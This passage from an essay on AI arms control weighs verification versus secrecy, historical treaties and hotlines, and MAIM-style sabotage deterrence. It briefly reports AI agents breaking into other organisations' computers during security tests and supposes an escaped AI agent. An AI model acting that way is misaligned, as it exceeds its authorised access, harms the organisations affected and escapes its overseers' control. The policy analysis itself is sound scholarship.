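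$$[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]S\ge \lambda G-k$$

Suppose *λ* is 0.2, *S* is 20 and *k* is 1. The chance of catching a cheat then has to be at least 31 per cent if the weapon is worth 50, and at least 94 per cent if it is worth 100. If the weapon is worth more than 105, even perfect detection isn't enough. An agreement on AI would therefore be hardest to sustain if leaders expected superintelligence to be decisive.

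Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of inspections that threatened to reveal too much. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein still obstructed inspectors at his palaces and other sites. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The same Iraqi agency protected Saddam and hid his weapons programmes, so inspecting it properly would have shown the Americans how to get past his security. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman think full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war. That is a bold claim, because the Bush administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam.

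Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships because spies could easily see a battleship being built. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to let them in. British officials feared that France would discover how few weapons Britain had and stop trusting its promise to help defend France against Germany.

Better technology has sometimes made inspections safer. For the 1987 treaty banning a class of missiles, American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was a banned type, without revealing details of the permitted ones.

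Nobody has an equally good sensor for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, note that inspectors in a nuclear power station learn little about a country's army. Inspectors checking an AI model, however, might need to see algorithms and training data with military and commercial value. Listing every data centre would also give a rival a list of targets. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes the same problem for military bases. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for example by running the two on different hardware.

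*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check records of how their chips were used. This wouldn't limit either country, but it would make surprises less likely. The records could still reveal how fast a country can assemble computing power and which sites do secret work. AI that gets better at spotting undeclared training runs would also get better at extracting those secrets, so better monitoring might make an agreement harder to reach. Daley adds that a country expecting a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to warn its rival.

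### Fear of losing control

A leader who thought nobody could control superintelligence would have a reason to hold back even if he didn't trust his rival. But fear of losing control can also make a leader race harder if he thinks his own country would be more careful than the rival. Chinese officials might see an accident at an American company as evidence that AI is dangerous, or only as evidence that Americans are careless.

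In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests, and in September a US–China dialogue and incident channel were announced. The agreement to hold talks came before the disclosures. The incidents may have made a reporting channel seem more useful, but they didn't lead to any agreed limits on AI development.

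Nuclear scares haven't reliably led to arms control either. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says it isn't obvious that Able Archer or Cold War false alarms made governments much more open to arms control. Able Archer does seem to have made Reagan keener on talks, but he didn't reach a major agreement until 1987, when he was dealing with a very different Soviet leader.

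### Hotlines and test bans

The Cuban missile crisis is the best example of a shared fright that led to agreements. Kennedy and Khrushchev had struggled to exchange messages quickly, so in June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct link for typed messages between Washington and Moscow. That August they banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year to check on underground tests, the Americans wanted seven, and the two sides never settled the difference. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

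In the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the hotline made a misunderstanding less likely, but it also gave the Soviets a quick way to make a threat. When Israel attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviets why American aircraft were heading towards the area. Two days later, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop fighting, and Johnson moved warships closer to Syria.

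Later crises show only limited signs of extra caution. American officials had the hotline in 1973 and still answered Brezhnev's warning with a nuclear alert that puzzled him. The hotline didn't help during Able Archer in 1983 because American leaders didn't know they had anything to explain. In February 1999 India and Pakistan promised to warn each other about missile tests and nuclear accidents, but by May they were fighting over Kargil.

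The United States and the Soviet Union never had another crisis as dangerous as the one over Cuba. The agreements that followed may have helped, but the memory of 1962 could explain both the agreements and the two countries' caution. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits later treaties with making the East-West rivalry more predictable. Yet Russia suspended its participation in inspections and data exchanges under one treaty in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, when predictability would have been especially valuable.

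The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research group, is more critical. It argues that American governments become so attached to arms control that they keep observing agreements long after their opponents have stopped. The Soviet germ weapons programme shows this danger is real. But an agreement that a rival can cheat on may still prevent accidents. For example, the new US–China channel could stop a president from mistaking an escaped Chinese AI agent for a deliberate attack, if he believed what China told him.

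### Threats of sabotage or promises of restraint?

Supporters of MAIM would rely on threats instead. Patell and Guest quote Hendrycks and Khoja's view that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a state's only safe course is to stop its rivals from building ASI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. A government can't credibly make that promise while threatening sabotage.

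The two approaches also conflict over hardening data centres. If American data centres stay easy to sabotage, a Chinese leader can afford to wait, because he knows he could still stop a dangerous project later. If the Americans start moving them underground, he may think he has to act soon or lose the chance. Someone who wants a country to ride out the AI race would harden the data centres anyway, to make an attack less likely to succeed. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, accepts that a country can't get the most out of both protection and reassuring vulnerability. (He also notes that it would be hard to keep the American AI industry vulnerable on purpose, because it is so large and belongs to so many companies.)

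Openness creates a similar conflict. If inspectors reveal where the most important AI chips are, they create a serious problem for a government trying to protect them. Under MAIM, revealing the location is partly the purpose, because a rival that knows where to strike has less reason to panic. Mueller thinks better methods of tracing cyberattacks are plainly desirable, but they would make the quietest forms of sabotage riskier and so weaken MAIM's mildest threats.

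Resilience looks like the safer choice if a country's nuclear deterrent would survive a rival's superintelligence, because the country could then recover from losing the race. If the superintelligence could disarm the country, spare data centres wouldn't save it, and its leader would find threats of sabotage much more attractive.
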